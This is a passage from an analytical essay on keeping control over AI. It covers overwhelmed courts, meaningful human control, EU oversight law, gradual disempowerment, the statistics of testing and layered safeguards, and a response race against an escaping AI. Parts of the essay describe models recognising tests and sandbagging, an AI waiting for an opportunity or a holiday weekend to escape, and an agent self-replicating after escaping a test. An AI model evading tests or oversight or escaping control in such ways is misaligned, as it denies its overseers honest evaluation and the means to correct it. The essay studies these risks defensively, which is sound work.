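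The court has no good way to handle the other 80. If it admits them, it lets in 60 fakes a week. If it excludes them, it throws out two-thirds of the genuine videos, and honest people lose cases they should have won. If it makes everyone wait, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and after a year the experts will have two years of work waiting.

Each AI here made the video its user asked for, and a monitor looking for scheming would have found none. The court still aims to decide cases on the facts, but it can no longer do so reliably. It lacks requisite variety because the disturbances have multiplied and it has no new ways to respond to them.

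The court in this example also has remedies that have little to do with restricting AI models. It could triple its staff of experts, or find a test that takes 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of 10 hours. It could also reduce the number of fakes, for instance by fining people who submit them, although the fines would have to deter 80 of the 90 fakes to bring the total back to 40. Science has a similar problem with mass-produced papers. Chin and colleagues report that one large online archive now accepts review articles in computer science only if they have already passed peer review. This protects the archive's moderators, but it shifts the work of checking to journals and conferences, which also receive large numbers of these papers.

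### From one person to everyone

Chin and colleagues apply their four requirements at three scales: individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. The same failure can look very different at each scale.

Shared AI models are an example. Suppose five banks each assess loans in their own way, and each wrongly refuses 20 percent of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same sound applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same model, it is 1 in 5. Each bank is as accurate as before and still controls its lending, but many more sound applicants can't get a loan from any of them. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for businesses' access to large language models by late 2025, so the worry is plausible. Real banks would presumably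 use different data and settings even with the same model, so their errors would be less alike than in this example.

Groups can also lose control by trying too hard to get it back. In a hypothetical case from the paper, an AI system that monitors a tense border starts making too many errors. The government feels it has lost control of the border and sends in troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring country sees this as aggression, and a fixable technical fault leads towards war.

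Humanity is the hardest case because it has no agreed list of goals and no central decision-maker. Chin and colleagues argue that it can still act as if it had a control loop, citing the ozone layer as an example. Scientists found that the layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is gradually recovering. This is encouraging, but the cause was a small group of chemicals. It is much harder to imagine governments agreeing on what AI has done to public debate, let alone on what to ban.

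### Meaningful human control

A different account starts from responsibility. In the debate over autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that these weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but few could say what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from philosophical work on free will.

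Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One example of a failure is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Because it relied on the wrong feature, its good results depended on luck in the choice of pictures. A weapon that identified soldiers by a similarly accidental feature would fail the tracking condition even if it had never hit a civilian.

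The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. With an autonomous weapon, we may not be able to trace responsibility to anyone. Nobody meets both requirements if the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, and the commanders know that the decision is theirs but overestimate what the weapon can do.

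This requires more than putting a person in the loop, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on satisfies neither condition. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require anyone to be present when the system acts. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists could be under meaningful human control if the city gave it a separate lane. The car also doesn't have to track its passenger's reasons above all others. It may track those of the legislators who wrote the traffic rules.

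The word "relevant" is the weak point, because somebody has to decide whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this. They also accept that meaningful control doesn't make an action good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why we can blame the commander for the attack.

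The litigants who fake evidence also have meaningful control of their AIs. The software does what they want, and they know what it does and that others would blame them for it. The conditions for meaningful control therefore work well for assigning responsibility for a single act, but every AI could meet them and the court could still fail.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar idea a legal duty. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people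 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The duty overlaps most with the tracing condition, because both require people who understand the system. The Act is stricter about timing, because people must be able to step in while the system is running. But it places its duties on companies and other organisations, and doesn't require any one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for what it does.

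A rule can give people the means to oversee a system, but making them use those means is much harder. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler with a slogan that many Koreans read as mocking the country's democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, the company's investigation found that an AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Somebody reportedly added the slogan later and never sent it for approval. Article 14 wouldn't have covered an advertisement in Seoul, but busy people in hospitals and welfare offices also approve things without reading them.

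The duty also covers only the system itself. A judge may have excellent oversight of the AI they use to research the law, but that won't help with the 80 unchecked videos.

### Control that holds up, and control over others

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, argued in 2022 that control comes in degrees and has several dimensions. These dimensions include whether a thing follows your wishes, whether you understand it, whether you can monitor it, and whether you can change or stop it. Different people may hold different parts of this control. Control is also more robust the wider the range of circumstances in which it holds. For example, a skilled driver stays in control when tired or in heavy rain, while a poor driver may do so only when rested and on a dry road.

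This kind of robustness is a property of people's control over the AI, not of the AI itself. Even if a system works perfectly in all conditions, its owner's control of it may be fragile, for example because only one engineer knows how to shut it down.

Control that depends on AI can be fragile in the same way. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which researchers gave some people an AI assistant to help them solve problems, then took it away without warning. In a test on fractions, these people solved 57 percent of the problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. They may well have done better while they had it, but their ability to reach the goal had come to depend on it being available. This matters little for skills that nobody needs without a machine, but a great deal for a doctor who may have to work through a power cut.

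Nyholm also asked whether control is always good. Self-control usually is, and many philosophers value it for its own sake, but control over another person usually isn't, with slavery the extreme case. If an AI is in effect an extension of its user, controlling it is like self-control. With a robot made to look and act like a person, Nyholm's main worry is that complete control over something that represents a person would symbolise something we rightly condemn. He is less worried about wronging the robot itself, because he doubts that robots will have minds like ours. Since it may be unsafe not to control such a robot, he suggests that people avoid building humanlike ones without a strong reason.

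Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody wants complete control. Even a domineering husband doesn't try to decide how often his wife blinks, and an AI would lose most of its usefulness if people dictated its every step. People want considerable control, and we often accept that some people have this over others, as parents do over their children and the head of a research project does over the team. Such control is legitimate within the limits of the role, so an employer may check your work but may not choose your religion.

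Vacek is right that control over people isn't always wrong, and the idea of limits set by a role is useful. But her examples have safeguards that robots lack, since employees can resign and children grow up. If a robot ever had a mind like a person's, its position would be more like that of a child who never grows up or an employee who can't leave, and neither arrangement seems acceptable. This concern doesn't apply to the AI in a spreadsheet.

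Nyholm's question is more pressing when those being controlled are human. Chin and colleagues' notion of control applies whether or not a goal is good, so a ruler who uses obedient AI to silence opponents gains control while everyone else loses it. They point out that this endangers democracies, where citizens restrain a government through their power to remove it. Saying that humanity should keep control of AI doesn't specify which humans will have it.

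### When every system obeys

People might also lose influence even if no tyrant takes power and no AI disobeys. In 2025, Kulveit, who also argued that control research could increase the danger, and several colleagues called this possibility "gradual disempowerment". As Chin and colleagues summarise it, AI could gradually displace people in the economy, culture and the state until they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Incentives within the economy, culture and the state could cause each to drift away from what people want.

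In an economy, this might start when a company replaces some of its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The AI works as intended, and customers get lower prices. As other companies do the same, fewer people earn wages, and those who still do have less power to strike. The government comes to depend more on taxes from AI companies than from workers, so it has less reason to listen to workers. People could lose power this way without anyone making an obvious mistake or any single decision handing it over.

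Small steps that would not look alarming in any single year can add up to a large change. If a ministry's officials make all its decisions today and give AI 5 percent of their remaining decisions each year, they will make only about 36 percent of the ministry's decisions after 20 years (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

That figure alone doesn't show that the officials have lost control, since they could be like the shepherd, who leaves most decisions to the dog. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that delegation doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On the paper's definition, permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of restoring it.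 The paper adds that this could happen while people survived and even prospered.

Their last point fits the idea that control has levels. People might reach all their everyday goals, such as a comfortable retirement, in a society where no vote or protest could change anything important. Testing only whether each AI obeyed its instructions would not reveal this, and neither would a survey of living standards. The proposals that Chin and colleagues attribute to Kulveit's group start with measuring how much influence people have lost. That seems sensible, but there is no agreed way to do it.

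The forecast is much less certain than the mechanism. Governments have often acted against powerful industries, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. Whether they would use their votes in time depends on how fast the change comes and whether people notice it.

### Whether this stretches the word too far

Critics can object that this account counts any failure to get what one wants as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues invite this objection by writing that people lose control all the time, such as when they miss trains or lose elections. A term that covers both a missed train and the end of civilisation doesn't help much in deciding what to worry about. A careless AI company could even use it to argue that loss of control is an everyday event.

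Their definition gives a better answer than their examples do. It excludes impossible goals, lucky results and things that would have happened anyway. It requires people to succeed reliably, but not every time, so a commuter who gets to work on time 95 days out of 100 is in control of the commute. By the same definition, a government that loses a fair election has lost control of who governs, but the voters have exercised their control. Claims about losing control become useful once they specify who has lost control of which goal. They should also include how bad the loss is and how long it lasts, two measures that Chin and colleagues mention from earlier research but leave out of their definition.

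Some social theorists make the opposite objection, that nobody really controls a society and outsiders can only nudge it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is mostly a difference in wording. They use "control" to mean shaping conditions and watching the results, and they say that without the word it would be hard to distinguish a government that can steer an economy from one that can't. This reply seems right.

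A more serious problem is that people can appear to gain control by wanting less. Chin and colleagues define control as a function, under which an entity is in control if, for every goal it sets, it has a system that can reliably achieve that goal. A town that wants a road, a school and a clinic but can reliably get only the road isn't in control. If it gives up on the school and the clinic, it meets the condition, although nothing has improved. People who slowly lost influence to AI might lower their hopes in the same way and never notice the loss.

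The obvious fix is to count the goals people could reach if they chose to, whether or not they still want them. By that count, the town could get one of three things before it gave up, and it can still get only one. This fits the spirit of the account, which treats a shrinking range of options as a loss of variety. But someone would have to decide which options to count, and people disagree about that too.

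Control is even harder to judge when AI changes the goals themselves. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If those users then voted for what they now wanted and got it, Chin and colleagues would judge whether they were in control by asking whether the new goals still served their deeper ideals. But people can also change their ideals for good reasons, such as after reading a book or talking to a friend. The definition has no test that separates this kind of persuasion from manipulation.

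The account also can't replace restrictions on AI in the worst case. Chin and colleagues offer it as a complement to research on AI that could completely undermine human oversight, and they concede that no amount of control over our own institutions would be enough against such an AI. It could shut down even well-run courts and hospitals at will, so we would have to restrict or align it to have any other kind of control. For the AI that is flooding the courts, having enough experts who can check a video may matter more than restricting or aligning the AI.

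## How strong a claim tests and layered safeguards can support

Most of what we know about an AI system's safety rests on tests, past use, and the hope that several safeguards will catch what one would miss, rather than on proof. Supporters of worst-case control think such evidence can justify using an AI that nobody trusts. Advocates of proof think it rarely can, and advocates of resilience plan for the failures this evidence doesn't reveal.

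Tens of thousands of tests can support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, if the tests resemble real use, but not a claim that it fails less than once in a billion. Adding safeguards can support the stronger claim only if the safeguards fail for different reasons.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use doesn't affect another. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n clean tests can reject any value of p that would have made such a run unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5 percent, the largest value that the tester can't reject satisfies

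(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators require it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the risk of a seizure could still be as high as 1 in 500.

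A failure doesn't make the claim impossible to support, but it makes the test longer.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to support "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

A system must fail much less often than the claim permits to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 20,000 uses, half the permitted rate, has a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. For one that fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance is 74 percent.

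The 95 percent also depends on the developer testing one system and accepting the result. A system that fails exactly once in 10,000 uses has a 5 percent chance of passing the test without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such systems and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

The bound covers only the mixture of cases in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 tests involve medical questions, the bound for medical questions is 1 in 100. Somebody also has to check the results. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to decide whether an AI agent did anything harmful in a test, 30,000 tests take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Developers can do that once, but not for every kind of harm and every new version.

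### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Some systems need much lower failure rates. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this isn't unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. By the rule of three, showing that equipment meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

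Testing many copies at once doesn't help enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait would be more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000, and such equipment is usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

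Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause any. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 after 130. Between those points, reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

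A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't fully rely on evidence gathered before the repair. This matters for AI because retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour may change others.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the system, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running for t₀ without failure is

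t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9 percent. An observer can justify more confidence only by starting with good reasons for it, such as a long record with similar systems, but such records are usually short. If a method has produced ten safe products out of ten, the corresponding estimate of the chance that the next is safe is 11/12, or about 92 percent, assuming it is like the others. A company whose first ten AI models did no serious harm is in a similar position, except that each model may be more capable than the last.

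These results limit how much reliability testers can show, but a system may be more reliable than that. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

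*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) concluded that the basic message still held after almost two decades. Littlewood and Strigini objected, however, to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit on the reliability that can be validated, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than its predecessor's 20 years earlier.

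Whether a given system needs to be so reliable is a separate question. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* raises it for safety-critical software in general. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might still reduce the risk because human surgeons also make mistakes. The same reasoning could justify an AI that drafts discharge letters, but not one whose rare failures were far worse than anything a person in the same job could cause.

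### What changes when the system is an AI

The rule of three applies only if tests are a fair sample of real use, the system behaves the same way in both, and testers recognise failures. Aircraft control software can come close to meeting these conditions, but a general-purpose AI meets none of them.

People use these systems for tasks that no tester thought of, so nobody can draw a fair sample of future uses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and behaviour afterwards. In one of their examples, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Casper and Mindermann report similar gaps for AI agents and add that results may depend heavily on the tools, memory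 and permissions the agent has during the test.

The more serious problem is that models can sometimes tell when somebody is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that this became more common in 2025, and Casper and Mindermann write that it "erodes trust in the validity of some assessments". In experiments, some models have also performed worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A test that underestimates a model's abilities can mislead even people who make no assumptions about the model's aims.

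A simple model shows how much evidence this can destroy. Suppose an AI recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, it fails as often as it would in real use. Only n(1 − r) of the tests then provide any evidence, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − r))

| Share of tests the AI recognises | Tests that count, out of 30,000 | 95% upper bound on failures in use |
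|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 30 | 1 in 10 |

Testers don't know r. They can look for signs of recognition, for example in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Recognition does no harm in itself, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, as an honest employee does during an audit. But testers can't tell from the results alone whether an AI always behaves well or does so only when tested.

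Even in tests that the AI doesn't recognise, its failures may not be spread evenly over time. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure for each input and noted that any other case would be harder. An AI that waits for an opportunity is an extreme example, because its failure rate could be zero until it gained access to something valuable. Thousands of copies of the same model might then act the same way.

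The third condition, recognising failures, has become more important because tests are easier to run. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject, computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests. They pointed out that the main doubts then shift to the test equipment and the method of judging whether an answer is right. A computer can feed a program billions of inputs in a few weeks, but no person can judge billions of answers. If an AI judge misses 40 percent of the failures, the 30,000 clean tests support a bound of only 1 in 6,000. The bound is weaker still if the judge misses the failures that matter most.

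Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The aviation engineers in 1993 were in a stronger position, because they could at least support moderate claims by testing. AI developers can do this too, but mainly for mistakes that the AI has no reason to hide, in uses that closely resemble the tests.

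### Multiplying safeguards

Several safeguards together might support a strong claim even if no single one can, an approach called defence in depth. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes layers that run from how developers train a model, through filters and monitoring, to society's ability to cope with failures. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a hole in one slice does no harm if the next slice covers it.

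Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters what users ask, and filters what the model answers. Each safeguard fails on 5 percent of dangerous requests. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

That is an impressive result for three mediocre safeguards. But now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a single shared cause that defeats all three. Requests in a language that was rare in the training data might be one, since Bengio and colleagues report that safeguards sometimes fail in such languages. The shared cause then accounts for 0.5 percent of dangerous requests, and each safeguard fails separately on another 4.5 percent. The chance that all three fail is about

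0.005 + 0.045³ ≈ 0.0051, or 1 in 196

If the company receives 1,000 dangerous requests a day, the independent safeguards let one through about every eight days. With the shared cause, they let through about five a day.

| Safeguards | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 196 |
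| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 200 |

When some failures share a cause, the fourth safeguard adds almost nothing, and no number of further safeguards of the same kind can bring the combined failure rate below 1 in 200. Halving each of the three safeguards' failure rates, with the same share of common failures, improves the combined rate to about 1 in 400. Reducing the share of common failures from a tenth to a hundredth instead improves it to about 1 in 1,600. The tenth is only an assumption, but a company that doesn't know the true share can't estimate the combined failure rate of its three safeguards to within a factor of 40.

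Engineers call this a common-cause or common-mode failure. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, explain why software is particularly prone to it. Two copies of a program will usually fail on the same input, whereas two identical pumps rarely wear out at the same time.

Writing programs separately doesn't make their failures independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini note that using different versions did help in such experiments, but much less than it would have with independent failures.

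One reason is that some requests are difficult for every safeguard. Suppose each of three safeguards fails on 1 percent of ordinary requests and 41 percent of difficult ones, and a tenth of requests are difficult. Each then fails on 5 percent of requests overall. Even if the safeguards share no flaw and their failures on any given request are independent, all three fail together on about 0.1 × 0.41³ = 0.7 percent of requests, or 1 in 145. An attacker makes this worse by looking for difficult requests.

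Testers also can't easily confirm that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failures, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. A test that can expose a strong connection between failures therefore can't rule out a weak one that still accounts for most of the risk.

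### Evidence that AI systems share weaknesses

Before 2025 there was little large-scale evidence on whether different language models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

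Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore not provide independent monitors.

The figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't directly give the chance that a set of safeguards will all fail. Some of the agreement may also arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, or because an error in the answer key makes models that agreed on the right answer look as if they had made the same mistake. These explanations seem unlikely to account for all of it, though. The study also found that shared errors had consequences in two practical tasks.

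In the first task, one model judged the answers of others. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct. An AI monitor that shares the blind spots of the AI it watches would also accept wrong answers as correct, even without any collusion.

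In the second task, hiring, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview, but about 20 percent got none. Some overlap in rejections is reasonable, since a weak application is weak for every firm, but the result shows how wrong a calculation that assumes independence can be.

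A failure that many organisations share is also a problem for insurers. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) summarises a report by the university and Zurich Insurance Group, which argues that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so failures could spread across businesses and whole industries. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all have the same cause, it will see 1,000 claims in about one year in a hundred and none in the others. The average is the same, but the insurer would need enormous reserves to survive a year with 1,000 claims.

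Safeguards can also weaken each other without sharing any flaw. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep costs below a limit, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and by 35 or 36 points for the next two.

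The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would miss sick patients, or to fix the problem when they did discover it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. Each agent in a team tended to stay within its own part of the job.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

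The evidence is limited because all the models came from Anthropic, including the one that read the transcripts and classified the agents' behaviour, which could share their blind spots. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and reduced checking explained the gaps less well. Still, the study undermines the common practice of estimating the strength of layers by multiplying miss rates measured separately. Suppose a reviewer misses 5 percent of problems when working alone, but 15 percent when it expects two others to check. Multiplying the solo rates suggests that three such reviewers would all miss 1 problem in 8,000, but multiplying the higher rates gives about 1 in 300. A company therefore has to measure its safeguards together, in the arrangement it will use.

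### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case's conclusion can be wrong in two ways, whichever of the four types of argument it uses. An unlikely failure may happen even though the stated rate is right, or the stated rate may be wrong. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* separates the system's actual chance of dangerous failure, which nobody will generally know, from the probability that an assessor can justify on the evidence, which is the only one a safety case can offer.

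Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend stating a claim together with the confidence that it is true. If people have confidence c that the failure rate is at most p, and the rate would be at most q if they were wrong, then

P(failure) ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × q

Suppose a developer is 95 percent confident that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the AI would fail at most once in 100 uses even if the developer is wrong, the bound on its overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,700. If nobody can limit how badly it might behave in that case, the calculation has to assume it fails every time, and the bound rises to about 5 percent. To then support an overall figure of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need, for example, to be 99.995 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 20,000.

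The confidence usually matters more than the claimed rate, so a developer often gains more by reducing q than by running more tests. A spending limit or an offline backup reduces q because it restricts the damage even if the argument about the AI is wrong. Advocates of control and of resilience largely agree on measures like these.

Developers can also combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results and a review of the model's training. Littlewood and Strigini found that this raises confidence, but not dramatically. The gain is smallest when both kinds of evidence share an assumption. For example, if the same AI judge graded the tests and reviewed the training records, one blind spot could cause errors in both.

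Proof offers a better way to combine evidence. Suppose an AI agent proposes a forbidden payment once in 1,000 requests, and a small program blocks any payment that breaks the rules. Because the program is so simple, experts can give a probability that it has no faults at all. If it has none, it never lets a forbidden payment through. Both can fail only if the program is faulty, so if that has a probability of 1 percent and is unrelated to the agent's mistakes, the chance that both fail on a request is at most

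1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Nobody has to measure how often the two fail together, which Butler and Finelli's testers could not do. If the agent is actively looking for faults, the first number becomes the chance that it would try. That chance could be much higher than 1 in 1,000, but the proof still reduces the risk a hundredfold. The argument doesn't work for a guard that is a large AI model, because no one could credibly give a probability that such a guard is perfect. It also covers only harms that somebody can write down as rules.

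Current practice is far from this. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards, but unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, they typically don't set numerical limits on risk. A few, such as those of xAI and Magic, set numerical thresholds for scores on tests of dangerous abilities. These scores can trigger further safeguards, but they aren't failure rates, so nobody can use them in the formula above.

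### Results that would change the argument

The sceptics' case against layers would weaken if safeguards turned out to fail together no more often than independence predicts. Checking for a strong connection takes fairly few trials. If three safeguards all fail on 1 in 200 attacks, 600 attacks have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that beats all three. A clean result in 600 trials would therefore count against a shared cause that common. Confirming a joint failure rate as low as 1 in 8,000 would take 24,000 trials. The attacks would have to be as good as those the developer expects to face, and the trials would have to test all the safeguards together. If the safeguards kept failing together, the developer would do better to replace one with a different kind of safeguard than to add a fourth.

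To check whether testing works on models that can recognise tests, researchers could train models to have a known bad behaviour and ask a separate team to find it without being told what it is. If the team found it in 59 models out of 59, the rule of three would put the team's miss rate below about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That would be good evidence that testing works, particularly if the models were skilled at recognising tests, although a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Repeated misses would support the view that a clean test record is weak evidence about a capable AI.

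The most informative evidence would be a public comparison of the failure rates developers predicted before release with the rates users then experienced. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that software engineers had missed the chance to collect such records, and that nobody even counted how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. If predictions were accurate over several generations of increasingly capable models, sceptics would have reason to accept moderate claims about the next one. If a model passed 30,000 tests but then failed once in every 1,000 uses, developers would have to stop treating the rule of three as a bound on the failure rate after release.

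## Whether lost control can be regained

Tests and layered safeguards leave some risk of a serious failure, so a lot depends on what people could still do after one. Yampolskiy expects no second chance, while LeCun and the advocates of resilience expect most failures to leave time for a response. The answer probably differs from one failure to the next, because recovery is a race. People have to detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible:

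detection time + decision time + action time < time to irreversible harm

The time available to respond varies widely. If an AI agent publishes a hospital's patient records, strangers may copy them within minutes, and no response can undo that. If the agent deletes the records and the hospital has an offline copy, the staff may have days to restore them.

### A worked example of the race

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an AI agent escapes from a test and copies itself to 10 other computers, and that the number of computers with copies doubles every 6 hours. Responders can clean as many as 10,000 computers, but beyond that the copies spread faster than anyone can remove them. The agent reaches that point after 6 × log₂(10,000/10) ≈ 60 hours. If the responders need 40 hours to detect the copies, 12 to agree on a plan and 12 to carry it out, they finish after 64 hours, about 4 hours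 too late.

They would win if they detected the copies 20 hours sooner. They would also win if they could clean ten times as many computers, which would move the deadline back by about 20 hours. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent doubles twice as fast.

| Improvement | Response time | Deadline if copies double every 6 hours | Deadline if copies double every 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
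| None | 64 hours | 60 hours | 30 hours |
| Detection 20 hours sooner | 44 hours | 60 hours | 30 hours |
| Ten times the capacity | 64 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours |
| Both | 44 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours |

Even with both improvements, the responders would be 4 hours too late against the faster agent, because its speed halves every deadline and committees still take as long to decide. The responders would also have to decide faster, for instance by settling in advance who may shut down what. If deciding took half an hour instead of 12 hours, the whole response would take 32.5 hours, and the responders would win if they also had the larger capacity.

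Average response times can mislead. A team that usually detects an intrusion in 20 hours may need 60 over a holiday weekend, and an AI trying to escape could wait for such a weekend.

### What counts as losing control

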